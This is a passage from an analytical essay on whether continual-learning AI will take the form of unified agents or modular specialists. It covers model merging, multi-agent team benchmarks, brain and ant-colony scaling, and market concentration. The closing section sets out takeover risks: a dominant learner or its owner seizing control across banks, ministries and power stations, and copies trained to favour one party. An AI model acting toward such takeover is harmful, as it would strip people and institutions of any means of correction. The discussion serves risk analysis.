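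Patel also asked how much a company would gain from having a million copies of Sutskever. Sutskever expected diminishing returns, because research benefits from people who think differently. Copies doing different jobs would have different experiences, which might make them more varied. But if the company regularly merged them into one model and replaced every copy with it, much of that variety could disappear.

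### What merging would require

The simplest way to merge what copies have learned is to collect records of their work and train one model on all the records. Cursor does this with Composer. But customers must hand over their records, and many will refuse. Merging the copies' weights instead would let each customer keep its data.

The two-weight network described earlier shows why this is difficult. Both weights start at 1. One copy learns that inputs of 1 and 0 should give an output of 3, so its first weight rises to 3. Another learns that inputs of 0 and 1 should give an output of 5, so its second weight rises to 5. Averaging the copies gives weights of 2 and 3, so each lesson is only half learned. Adding both changes to the original weights gives 3 and 5, which keeps both lessons.

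Now suppose both copies had learned the first lesson. Averaging would give the first weight its correct value of 3, but adding the changes would raise it to 5. The best method therefore depends on how much of what the copies learned is the same. In a large network, two copies will usually have learned some of the same lessons and some different ones, and those lessons will involve many of the same weights.

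Ordinary training already involves a kind of merging. Developers divide each batch of data among many chips, which calculate weight changes separately and then average them. This works because every chip starts each step with the same weights. Copies that learn separately for months lack that common starting point, and merging them can fail as badly as when Morrison and colleagues averaged their specialists.

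Merging can work much better than that. *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024) tested four methods on models with 1 to 64 billion parameters, merging up to eight experts at a time. The methods worked better with larger models and with experts trained from a base model that could already do many tasks without examples. Merging eight large experts often produced a model that generalised better than one trained on all their tasks together.

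*Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that larger models are easier to merge. With nine experts, the average prediction error fell from 0.739 for models with half a billion parameters to 0.430 for models with 32 billion, though some of that difference arises because larger models predict text better even without merging. In the same study, five experts were enough for 85 per cent of the possible improvement, and six for 90 per cent.

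Patel's company would have to repeatedly merge thousands or millions of copies. If only one copy in a thousand had learned a rare skill, simple averaging would shrink that copy's change to a thousandth of its original size. Tests with eight or nine experts are too small to show whether better methods could preserve such skills.

Some lessons should not be merged. Two hospitals may use the same abbreviation for different drugs, and neither may want its patients' details in a model that the other uses. Pooling is better suited to general skills, such as reading a scan or finding an error in a program. More specific lessons can be kept separate in notes or adapters, and copies of the model that are allowed to share what they find can also do so by sending each other messages.

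### One agent or a team

Dividing work among agents takes effort even if they all have the same weights, because each has to tell the others what it has found. Researchers have measured the effect of dividing work by comparing one agent with a team on the same budget. Most of these teams consist of copies of one model, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether the agents should be trained separately.

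In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In the first kind of team, a manager assigned the work. In the second, the agents talked to one another as equals, and the third combined these two arrangements. In the fourth, the agents worked independently and a program joined their answers. The table gives the average success rate of the best kind of team for each set of tasks, and choosing the best kind each time slightly favours teams.

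| Tasks | One agent | Best team | Kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | Manager |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 34.7% | Equals |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | Equals |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | 35.0% | Independent |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 51.1% | Manager and equals |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | Manager and equals |

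Financial analysis divides well among agents, because one can read a company's filings while another follows the news and a third studies its operations. The Minecraft tasks, by contrast, are short sequences in which each step depends on the last. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the wall. A team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, although neither job needed a separate agent. The team used up much of its budget on messages.

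Across all the tasks and kinds of team, the average difference was close to zero. Kim and colleagues estimate that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45 per cent of the time, because there is less left to gain. However, teams helped slightly on the office tasks, even though a single agent already succeeded 63 per cent of the time. If the pattern is broadly right, teams will be worthwhile on fewer tasks as models improve. The comparison may also overstate the benefit of teams, because Kim and colleagues matched the maximum number of steps but, by their figures, teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent.

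Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to expect teams to do worse. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything that a single agent can read, and M the messages that a team makes from C. Since M contains nothing about Y that was not already in C,

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. An agent that makes perfect use of C should therefore do at least as well as one that sees only M.

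Tran and Kiela tested this with questions that require linking several facts. With 1,000 tokens for reasoning, single agents averaged 41.8 per cent and the best kind of team 38.8 per cent. With 10,000 tokens, the scores were almost equal, at 42.6 and 42.3 per cent. However, real models use their input imperfectly. When 70 per cent of the text was replaced with random tokens, a team that worked through the question in steps did better than a single agent.

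Long tasks can create a similar problem, because an agent's own history fills its context. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) models the choice between a single agent and a team as a trade-off between errors caused by a long context and errors made when one agent hands work to another. Suppose a fresh agent makes a fatal mistake on one step in 1,000, and each handoff adds the same risk. A single agent has no handoffs, but after 100 steps its context is full enough to raise its failure rate to three steps in 1,000. On a 100-step task, the single agent succeeds 90 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for a team that hands over after every step. The team does better on tasks longer than about 200 steps. At 1,000 steps it succeeds 14 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for the single agent. If a long context added less risk than a handoff, the single agent would do better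 at any length.

Many reports of successful teams compare them with one attempt by one model, which uses much less computing. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) reanalysed nine studies, including those by Kim and colleagues and by Tran and Kiela. A team had beaten a single attempt in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these the advantage disappeared when the single model could answer several times and its answers were put to a vote. On average, teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower than votes or baselines with matched budgets. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so this average may understate how well teams perform in general.

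Teams do not always score lower. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) found that a team with a planner, an executor and a critic tied with a single agent, and did no better with two to three times as much computing. One of the nine studies, *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026), found a small advantage for teams on a difficult multiple-choice exam. Voting reached 68.7 per cent, debate between agents 70.0 per cent, and a system that combined five different models 71.4 per cent.

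The five-model system resembles a set of modular services more than a team of identical copies does. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi argues that communication can help when the models make different mistakes, when an outside program can check the answers, or when each agent has different evidence. Separately trained specialists might well make different mistakes and have different evidence, but they would still have to pass on what they know.

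In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment, five agents had to choose among four candidates. Each agent saw evidence that favoured the wrong candidate, plus a different part of the evidence for the right one. After debating, they chose correctly 18 per cent of the time, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. A single copy of the same model that saw all the evidence chose correctly 92.5 per cent of the time. The model had only 8 billion parameters, and a stronger one would probably share its evidence better. Still, the result is a reason for caution about giving each specialist only part of the knowledge that a decision requires.

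Teams did much better on long tasks where a program could score every attempt. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, gave agents 12 hours for each of 12 tasks, such as speeding up software for GPUs and writing formal mathematical proofs. Each team had ten copies of a 27-billion-parameter model, which posted on a shared forum what they had tried and how well it had worked. When both approaches used 100 agents in total, the best of ten teams beat the best of 100 lone agents on 10 of the 12 tasks.

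A simple formula explains most of this. If attempts have a mean score of μ and a standard deviation of σ, the best of N attempts scores about

μ + σ√(2 ln N)

when N is large. The second term grows very slowly, so it can be better to make each attempt stronger than to make more attempts. On a task that involved classifying the nodes of a network, lone agents averaged 52.1 points with a standard deviation of 11.8, while teams averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. Using exact values for small N, the model predicts about 82 for the best of 100 agents and 92 for the best of ten teams.

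The improvement came from sharing. On the same task, a team of ten averaged 79.0, while the best of ten agents that worked alone scored 69.1. Doubling a single agent's time from 6 hours to 12 raised the average score by only 0.7 points, whereas two agents that shared notes for 6 hours gained 5.4 points. Copies can therefore benefit from one another's experience as soon as they write it down, without any change to their weights.

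Adding agents to a team did not keep improving its results. On all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tested a team of 100, it scored lower than a team of 64, and ten separate teams of ten beat it by 8 to 30 per cent. Agents copied one another's best solutions, which helped small teams but led large ones to settle on a single approach. Each of the larger team sizes was run only one to five times, but the result fits Sutskever's doubts about a million identical researchers. In web development, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight, although this measures efficiency, not website quality.

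Wang and colleagues also replaced the forum with a manager that assigned work and collected reports. On three tasks, these teams did worse than both teams with a forum and agents working alone, because the workers had to wait for the manager and could not learn directly from one another. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, however, teams with a manager did best on financial analysis. O'Neill and Partridge expect a router to choose between specialists, which would make the specialists similarly dependent on a central program. For long, exploratory work, the specialists might do better with a shared record that they can all read.

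## What brains and insect colonies suggest

The teams in those experiments used part of their budget to send messages, and brains also use resources to communicate. Neurons send signals through fibres, which take up space, use energy and cause longer delays as they get longer. Animals also need resources to learn, and social insects divide their work among many small brains. If these demands favour specialisation in living things, they might also favour it in AI, but only where software faces the same demands.

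### Wiring a larger brain

Suppose every neuron in a brain sent a connection to every other neuron. With U neurons, each would have U − 1 outgoing connections, so the total would be

C = U(U − 1).

For every neuron to connect to every other, a hundred neurons would need 9,900 connections and a thousand would need 999,000, so ten times as many neurons need about a hundred times as many connections. The 86 billion neurons of a human brain would need about 7 × 10²¹. *Evolution of the human brain* uses this relationship to explain why adding neurons eventually stops helping. Once connections make up most of a brain's mass, further growth lengthens the distance signals travel, and the delay cancels the benefit of the extra neurons.

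*Neuronal interconnection as a function of brain size* (Ringo, 1991) reached a similar conclusion with an explicit model. If a larger brain kept the same percentage of its neurons in direct contact, connections would take up much of its extra volume and the longer fibres would slow it down. The percentage therefore has to fall as brains grow. Ringo suggested that larger brains may be more specialised as a result, since neurons that cannot all communicate directly have to do much of their processing in smaller groups.

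Later measurements fit this prediction. *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity* compared 14 primate species by the share of possible links between brain regions that exist. This share fell from 52 per cent in the Senegal galago, a small nocturnal primate, to 31–37 per cent in the great apes, including humans. The shortest links made up 36 per cent of the total in the galago and 60 per cent in humans. In *The hypothesis of neuronal interconnectivity as a function of brain size*, Hänggi, Jäncke and colleagues found a related pattern among people, with larger brains favouring connections within each hemisphere over connections between the two.

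Biologists can also estimate how much wiring a brain needs from the volume of its white matter, the tissue that contains its long fibres. *A universal scaling law between gray matter and white matter* (Zhang and Sejnowski, 2000) reports that the volume of white matter in the cortex grows as the volume of grey matter, which contains most of the cell bodies, to the power of 4/3, less a small correction. With an exponent of exactly 4/3, ten times as much grey matter would come with about 22 times as much white matter. Wiring would take up a growing share of larger brains, but far less than connecting every neuron to every other would require.

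Researchers dispute whether one law covers all mammals. *White Matter Volume and White/Gray Matter Ratio in Mammalian Species* compared several groups of mammals and found no universal relationship between white and gray matter volume. *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification* found that the volume of the cortex rises with the number of neurons to the power of 1.65 in rodents and 0.97 in primates. Ten times as many neurons therefore take up about 45 times the volume in a rodent but about nine times in a primate. Steeply rising resource needs in one design are weak evidence that another design will have them too, in neural networks as well as in mammals.

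Energy use is more regular. Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, combined neuron counts with glucose use measured in awake mice, rats, squirrels, macaques, baboons and humans. The human brain had 1,213 times as many neurons as the mouse brain, but average energy use per neuron varied only 1.4-fold across the six species and showed no trend with brain size. A billion neurons need about 6 kilocalories a day, so a human brain needs about 516, or 25 watts. *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* calls this constancy remarkable because neurons in larger brains tend to be larger. These neurons are also less electrically active on average.

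A brain's energy use grows in proportion to its number of neurons, much as the computation for a language model grows in proportion to its active parameters. If every neuron connected to every other, energy use per neuron would probably rise steeply with brain size. The proportional growth is some evidence against a general rule that larger minds need disproportionately more resources. It does not test O'Neill and Partridge's claim directly, because their claim is about the range of a system's knowledge and the resources needed to update it, whereas the measurements are from resting animals with brains of different sizes.

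Even if a brain's energy use rises only in proportion to its number of neurons, scarce food can limit its growth. Herculano-Houzel estimates that an orangutan's brain needs about 180 kilocalories a day. In months with little fruit, females eat at most about 1,800 kilocalories a day, which is too little to maintain their weight. A human ancestor with a brain of that size would have needed another 180 kilocalories a day to double its neurons. Herculano-Houzel discusses the proposal that cooking removed this limit by making food quicker to eat and richer in usable energy. If so, our ancestors' extra energy supported a larger single brain, and a developer whose revenue grows may similarly spend the extra money on a larger general model.

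Artificial networks have a similar wiring problem. Doubling a layer's inputs and outputs quadruples its weights. Dividing the layer into eight separate blocks would cut the number of weights to an eighth. This is a good reason to make a large model sparse, as a mixture of experts does, but a weaker reason to build separate models, because one model can contain all the blocks. Weights are also numbers in memory, so unlike nerve fibres they do not get longer as the model grows, although sending data between more chips takes time.

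### Networks that pay for connections

Large brains differ from small ones in many ways, so comparisons between species cannot show that wiring costs cause modules to form. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, used simulated evolution to test whether they do. They started with random networks, let the better ones leave more offspring, and mutated the connections of each new generation.

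The networks received input from an artificial retina with eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right. Certain patterns counted as objects, and a network had to determine whether there was an object on both sides. In half the runs, only accuracy affected which networks reproduced. In the other half, networks with shorter total wiring also had an advantage, although the researchers took wiring length into account only a quarter of the time.

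After 25,000 generations, Clune and colleagues measured the networks' modularity with a score called Q. Q compares the number of connections inside groups with the number expected in a random network, using the division into groups that gives the highest score. The median Q was 0.42 with a connection cost and 0.18 without one. The left and right pixels fed into separate modules in 56 per cent of the runs with a connection cost and in none of the runs without one. Networks evolved with a connection cost were also slightly more accurate, with a median accuracy of 100 per cent against 98 per cent.

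The researchers then changed the question so that an object on either side was enough. Networks that had evolved with a connection cost adapted in a median of 3 generations, while the others took 65. When the question changed from "either side" to "both sides", the medians were 12 and 222.5 generations. A modular network could keep its left and right detectors and change only the part that combined their outputs.

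This is close to the benefit that the cost argument claims for specialists. But the modules appeared inside one network, and only because selection penalised connections. Many tangled networks also solved the original task perfectly, so selection for accuracy alone did not favour modular networks over them. If connections between parts of a model cost a developer little, the same pressure may be absent.

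The retina task also divided neatly in two. When Clune and colleagues used a task that needed all eight pixels together, a connection cost still made networks more modular, but less so than on the retina task. *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015) found that a connection cost also arranged modules into hierarchies, and that hierarchical networks adapted faster even when the researchers controlled for modularity. However, *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) found that dividing a network's structure generally made its parts specialise in different functions only when the division was extreme. A developer who splits a model into parts therefore cannot assume that each part will learn a separate subject.

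Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, asked whether such networks also forget less. Their simulated animals had to learn which foods were poisonous. Summer and winter each had four foods of their own, two of them poisonous. Each animal lived through three summers and three winters, each lasting five days. The poisonous foods changed from one lifetime to the next, so the animals could not inherit the answers. An animal that forgot over the winter which summer foods were poisonous had to risk eating poison again.

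An animal that ate everything or nothing scored 0.5, and a perfect one scored 1. After 20,000 generations, networks with a connection cost scored a median of 0.94, compared with 0.78 for networks without one. They also had fewer connections, with a median of 35.5 compared with 82.

To test whether memory explained the difference, Ellefsen and colleagues repeated the experiment but erased the animals' memories at the end of every season. Both kinds of network then scored 0.91, so the connection cost had helped only when the animals could remember. The networks without the cost did better than they had with their memories intact, which suggests that old lessons had been interfering with new ones.

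In 31 per cent of the runs with a connection cost, the network separated the reward and punishment signals from the signals about food, compared with 4 per cent of the other runs. In those networks, one module controlled when to learn and the rest of the network held what the animal had learned. *Diffusion-based neuromodulation can eliminate catastrophic forgetting in simple neural networks*, a later study of the same problem, points out that separate modules for different tasks, such as one for summer foods and another for winter foods, did not emerge.

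The benefit also depended on neuromodulation, chemical signalling that can turn learning up or down at particular connections. Without simulated neuromodulation, networks scored 0.72 with a connection cost and 0.70 with no cost. The advantage shrank when seasons were longer, and Ellefsen and colleagues could not rule out that having fewer connections reduced forgetting by itself. Their results support sparse networks that control where learning happens, as Lin and colleagues' model with memory slots did, but do not directly support using a separate network for each subject.

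### What a memory costs a fly

Learning takes energy that animals could otherwise use to survive. The clearest evidence comes from fruit flies, which have two kinds of lasting memory. Long-term memory requires the fly to make new proteins. Anaesthesia-resistant memory does not and uses less energy, but according to *Reinforcement learning when your life depends on it* it typically fades within four days.

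In *A cost of long-term memory in Drosophila*, Mery and Kawecki (2005) taught flies to associate an odour with a mild shock. Lessons with rests between them produced long-term memory, and lessons without rests produced the less demanding kind. The researchers then left the flies without food or water. Fagan (2005), reporting on the experiment for the website Alzforum, writes that flies with new long-term memories died an average of four hours earlier than the control flies, a reduction of 19 per cent. Flies with the less demanding memory survived as long as the controls.

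Flies seem to prepare for the energy demands of long-term memory. In *Upregulated energy metabolism in the Drosophila mushroom body* (2017), Placais, De Tredern and colleagues observed that flies doubled their sugar intake early in the formation of long-term memory. Energy use also rose in the mushroom body, the fly's main memory centre, and the memory did not form without this rise. ESPCI Paris' *When learning makes the Brain Hungry* (2026) describes newer work in which learning briefly changed how the fly's brain sensed the body's energy reserves.

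*To Favor Survival Under Food Shortage, the Brain Disables Costly Memory* (Plaçais and Preat, 2013) tested whether starving flies save energy by learning differently. Flies that had gone without food for 21 hours could still remember a dangerous odour the next day. A drug that blocks protein production impaired this memory in fed flies but not in starved ones. A drug that impairs a less energy-intensive kind of memory affected only the starved flies. Hunger had switched them from the kind of memory that requires protein production to the kind that uses less energy.

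The researchers then forced starved flies to form long-term memories by activating certain dopamine neurons. These neurons had a heat-sensitive channel, so warming the flies briefly after each lesson activated them. The flies survived for about 30 per cent less time without food and water. Activating the neurons did not shorten survival in untrained flies, or in flies that received the odours and shocks separately and so had nothing to associate. The shorter survival must therefore have come from forming the memory.

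Starved flies do form long-term memories of odours that lead to sugar. Plaçais and Preat suggest that finding food makes up for the energy used to remember where it was. A developer faces a similar trade-off when deciding whether to train a lesson into an agent's weights or leave it in the agent's notes.

The ability to learn well may also have lasting drawbacks. Kawecki's group bred flies to learn quickly and found that their lives were 15 per cent shorter on average, as The New York Times (2008) reported. Flies bred for long life were up to 40 per cent worse at learning. *Insulin signaling represents a gating mechanism between different memory phases* lists reports of other drawbacks, including poorer foraging in bumblebees, slower development in mites and fewer offspring in guppies and butterflies.

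These losses are hard to avoid because one fly cannot give its memory to another. If a thousand flies each had to learn about the same odour under Mery and Kawecki's conditions, they would lose about 4,000 hours of life in total. Copies of a language model can share the result of one training run. A customer who pays for a private update is more like the fly, though the 40 cents or so estimated earlier is a far smaller sacrifice.

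### Weights that move back and forth

The fly experiments measure what learning costs but not why it costs so much. Li and van Rossum (2020), in *Energy efficient synaptic plasticity*, offer one explanation with a simple model. Nobody knows exactly how much energy it takes to change a synapse, a connection between two neurons. They assumed that the energy is proportional to the size of the change, whether the synapse becomes stronger or weaker. The total for all synapses and all steps is then

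M = Σᵢ Σₜ |wᵢ(t) − wᵢ(t − 1)|,

where wᵢ(t) is the strength of synapse i after step t. If a synapse goes from 1 to 3 and then back to 2, it uses three units of energy, although going straight from 1 to 2 would have used one.

Much of this waste comes from lessons that partly undo one another. The researchers studied a perceptron, a single artificial neuron that learns to sort patterns into two classes. With N synapses, it can learn up to about 2N random patterns. For P patterns, the energy it uses exceeds the minimum by a factor of roughly

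√(πP) / (2 − P/N).

With 1,000 synapses, this factor is about 26 for 500 patterns, 56 for 1,000 patterns and 770 for 1,900 patterns, though Li and van Rossum put the last figure at about 900. The energy needed rises steeply as the neuron approaches its storage limit.

This has a surprising consequence for specialists. Li and van Rossum also give a formula for the number of updates a perceptron needs, 2P/(2 − P/N)². Each update changes every synapse by one step, so multiplying the number of updates by N gives the total energy. The table shows the total energy for 1,900 patterns.

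| Synapses | Total change, in steps |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 380 million |
| 2,000 | 7 million |
| 10,000 | 12 million |
| 100,000 | 97 million |

A network barely large enough to learn a task uses over 50 times as much energy learning it as a network twice its size. Beyond that size, energy use rises again because each update changes more synapses. Li and van Rossum found the same pattern when they trained larger networks to recognise handwritten digits. If language models behaved similarly, a small specialist would take little energy to teach only while it had spare capacity. A company that shrank a model as far as its task allowed, to save on running costs, might increase the energy needed for later updates.

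The digit networks used at least 20 times the minimum energy. Li and van Rossum's remedy, synaptic caching, gives each synapse a temporary part and a permanent part. Learning first changes the temporary part, which takes little energy to alter but fades. When the temporary changes pass a threshold, the synapses make them permanent and reset the temporary part to zero. This saves energy because changes that cancel out before then are never made permanent. In a simulation of spiking neurons, caching saved 80 per cent of the energy, on the generous assumption that temporary changes never faded and took no energy to maintain.

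*Competitive plasticity to reduce the energetic costs of learning* compares caching to batching in machine learning, where a developer combines the lessons from many examples before changing the weights. Caching also resembles the memory system that Dorovatas and colleagues propose for agents. In each case, a single learner saves resources by first storing new lessons in a way that takes little energy or computation.

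The energy figures themselves do not apply to AI, because a GPU does the same arithmetic whether a weight changes by a little or a lot.

### Energy use in insect colonies

An ant colony divides its work among separate brains, so it resembles modular services more closely than a single brain does. Larger colonies also tend to use less energy for their size. *Reverse social contagion as a mechanism for regulating mass behaviors* describes experiments in which a colony's energy use grew as its mass to the power of 0.72 (±0.13). At 0.72, a colony ten times as heavy uses 5.2 times as much energy, or about half as much per gram. Within the stated margin, the saving per gram ranges from 29 to 61 per cent.

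Size itself seems to be part of the cause. *An Integrated Perspective on the Causes of Hypometric Metabolic Scaling in Animals*, a review of why larger animals use less energy per gram, cites experiments in which changing a colony's size changed its energy use. One hypothesis is that larger groups divide labour more finely, so each worker does fewer kinds of task and does them more efficiently. If that were the main reason, it would support the cost argument.

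The review also describes other explanations for the saving. Workers in larger colonies are less active on average, which accounts for only part of it. In some species with workers of different sizes, larger colonies have a higher proportion of big defensive workers, which use less energy per gram.

Inactivity and specialisation are easy to confuse in these figures. If a colony doubles from 1,000 ants to 2,000 but still has only 300 at work, its energy use per ant falls, although no ant has become more specialised or better at its job. *Reverse social contagion* explains colony energy use by the numbers of active and inactive workers. *Dynamic workforce modulation and foraging efficiency in Eusocial insect colonies* presents a mathematical model in which colonies regulate energy use through the share of foragers that are active. The model leaves out differences in workers' experience. A company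 with a hundred specialist models can likewise save electricity by keeping most of them switched off, but it can do the same with copies of a general model.

Comparisons between species give specialisation little support. *Divergent evolution of colony‐level metabolic scaling in ants* (Pequeno and Glazier, 2025) compares data on 51 ant species. In some, the workers come in several physical types, which is the most visible kind of specialisation. If such specialisation made large colonies efficient, energy use should rise more slowly with colony mass in these species, but it rose more steeply. It also rose more steeply in species higher up the food chain, so diet and way of life affect the result, and this kind of comparison cannot isolate the effect of worker types.

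*Evolution of neurometabolic frugality in harvester ants* found no significant relationship between a species' colony size and the resting energy use per gram of its individual workers. Large colonies could still save energy by how they organise work, which measurements of resting ants would miss. Coordination may also use energy. In 2022, *Metabolic scaling of fire ants (Solenopsis invicta) engaged in collective behaviors* noted that researchers had not systematically measured the energy used in collective behaviour, and asked whether such behaviour saves energy or uses more.

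A colony uses most of its energy to keep its members alive and moving. So even if division of labour clearly saved energy, that would be stronger evidence about the energy needed to run specialists than about the energy needed to update them.

### Copies, bodies and goals

Some of the strongest reasons for specialisation among animals do not apply to software. People can share their skills only through slow methods such as teaching and writing, so each new surgeon must train for years. If a profession takes 10,000 hours to learn, a person with 80,000 working hours who learned eight professions would have no time left to practise any of them. A developer, by contrast, can copy a trained model and pool what the copies learn.

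Animals also have to learn with the same brain that keeps them alive. A fly that uses energy to form a memory has less left for surviving the next day. An AI developer, however, can train a new version while frozen copies serve users, so the update takes money from other uses but doesn't interrupt the work.

The wiring evidence also gives only limited support to modular services because a brain with many specialised parts still belongs to one agent. When someone bakes bread, some brain areas recognise the flour, others help to read the recipe, and others control the hands. They all contribute to one plan, and the person can use what they learn about dough in later plans. Wiring costs may explain why such areas exist, and the simulations by Clune, Ellefsen and their colleagues show how similar costs can produce modules in artificial networks. But each of those networks was also a single system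 with a single measure of success. The closest parallel in AI to this kind of modularity is a mixture of experts.

A colony is different because its workers have separate brains and bounded jobs, and it can lose a forager without losing what the others know. In that respect it resembles a set of services. But an ant colony needs thousands of brains partly because it needs thousands of bodies, since one ant cannot dig a tunnel and fetch food at the same time. A general model can do many jobs at once by running more copies. In species with only one type of worker, the ants are more like copies of one model doing different jobs than like specialists designed and trained separately.

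## What each outcome means for unipolar and multipolar risk

Modular AI services wouldn't necessarily spread power out, because one company might own them all. A unified agent wouldn't necessarily concentrate power either.

### Owners, bases and rivals

One company could own all the specialists. Power can also concentrate among the firms that supply the base models the specialists share, as Barnett expected. The fixed cost of a leading base model is so high that only a few firms can supply one, and Barnett thought a firm two orders of magnitude behind the leader would have almost no market. Millions of specialised AIs could then depend on three or four suppliers.

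Such a supplier could raise its prices, turn a customer away, or replace the base model, so that every adapter's owner would have to retrain. Publishing the weights reduces this power, because the supplier cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

More than one company can build a unified agent, so unified agents would not necessarily lead to a single dominant power. Such a power would also need a lead that its rivals can neither close nor resist, and software design does not guarantee one.

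| | One party in control | Several parties in control |
|---|---|---|
| Modular services | One company owns a translator, a tutor, a programmer and all the other specialists, or the base they all need | Hospitals, newspapers and universities each train and own an expert, as FlexOlmo allows |
| Unified agent | One company puts a copy of its learner in every job and merges what the copies learn, as Patel imagined | Four companies each run a general learner and compete for the same customers |

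Control can move from one column to the other without any change in the software. For example, when SpaceX bought Cursor, Composer changed owners but remained the same kind of system.

### How far ahead the leaders are

Today's market is closest to the bottom right of the table, although most of its models are still frozen when deployed. According to Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, there are four substantive providers of closed models, whose weights stay private. In October, leading models from four companies scored within five points of one another in ratings by the testing firm Artificial Analysis (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55, and the best models from OpenAI and Google each scored 53.

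Closed models would give their owners less power if anyone could soon download something as good. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the delay from the day a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score to the day the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open model had replaced it. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

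Other measures give longer delays. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* found that, across 17 benchmarks, open models trailed by 4 to 6 months on public tests but by 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions are unpublished. Open models may therefore look somewhat better on public tests than they are. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models. If a company holds each model back for three months before release, a public gap of three months means an actual gap of six months.

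A lead of that size probably wouldn't give any company decisive power at the present pace of progress. It could matter much more if AI sped up AI research. If the leader's research ran ten times as fast as today's, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the current rate. Rivals would speed up too, but later.

Publishing weights also disperses power less than the word "open" suggests. A user of Kimi K3 needs about 70 H100s just to hold the weights. *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot, Kimi K3's developer, stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling the model because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. Interconnects also describes the adoption of open models as "brutally concentrated".

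A downloaded model is a snapshot that lacks whatever the developer's own version learns later. Snapshots are therefore less valuable when models improve more through use.

### The loop from users to experience

Continual learning could concentrate power by itself. A popular model gathers more experience, which makes it better, and the improvement attracts more users.

How far this goes depends on how quickly the returns to experience diminish. Suppose two companies start with equally good models, and a model gains one point each time its total experience doubles. If the leader has 80 per cent of the users, it collects four times as much experience as its rival. That is two doublings, so its lead settles at two points unless the market shares change.

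| Leader's share of users | Leader's experience, relative to the rival's | Long-run lead |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | None |
| 80% | 4 | 2 points |
| 95% | 19 | 4.2 points |
| 99% | 99 | 6.6 points |

The loop becomes dangerous if a two-point lead is enough to attract most of the remaining users, because each gain in share then widens the lead. The loop stops early if users care more about price, or if two points make no difference to their work. If the model learned as much from each extra job as from the one before, the lead would grow forever even with constant shares.

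There is some reason to expect a real feedback loop. Cursor already turns its users' behaviour into updates within hours. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could pull ahead by using reinforcement learning on feedback from their own users. A developer that releases its weights gets less of this feedback, because many people use its model on someone else's servers and the records stay there. The leader also encounters rare problems sooner, as in Drexler's example of a fleet of cars. Customers whose assistant has spent two years learning their firm's habits may also be reluctant to start again with another supplier.

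However, the measured gains are small. Cursor's live updates improved its main metrics by a few per cent. Lock-in also depends on where an assistant stores what it has learned, because a private adapter is tied to its base model, while written rules can move to another model.

Imitation also limits the loop. A competitor can train on a leading model's answers, hire the people who built it, or copy the method once it knows the method works. Raschka's figures don't show open models falling steadily further behind. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. This is weak evidence, because few developers have yet updated their models from live use. If many start to do so and the delays lengthen, the loop will be the obvious explanation.

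Customers may also divide the experience among several companies, for example if law firms withhold their cases from a supplier that also serves their opponents. Interconnects predicts that open models will gain in repetitive and specialised work, and notes that the price of a task falls sharply once an open model can do it. The users most likely to switch to open models are then those with the most routine work, who would otherwise supply the most experience.

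So the loop looks more likely to protect a lead within one line of work than to give one company the whole economy. A learner that transferred lessons well between fields would be an exception, because experience with any customer would improve its work for all of them. No such learner exists yet, but advocates of a unified agent hope to build one.

### One dominant learner

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictator or an AI. The concept is neutral. A singleton could end arms races, for instance, because it would have no rivals. But if its goals were bad, or became bad, no outside power could correct them.

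A dominant learner could do harm well before it became a singleton, because so many people would rely on the same weights. If one model helps with 10 million prescriptions a day and an update makes it wrong about one in 100,000, it will give bad advice on 100 prescriptions a day. A hundred careless doctors might do as much damage, but a colleague could catch their mistakes, whereas another copy of the model would probably repeat the error.

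The worse danger is a takeover, either by the system or by whoever controls it. A learner that worked in every bank, ministry and power station would know those institutions from the inside, and no comparable system could stop it. Its owner could use it to take over even if the system never misbehaved. In the past, anyone who wanted to seize a country needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some could refuse. A person who controlled the updates could instead train every copy to favour one party, and might need only a few engineers to help.

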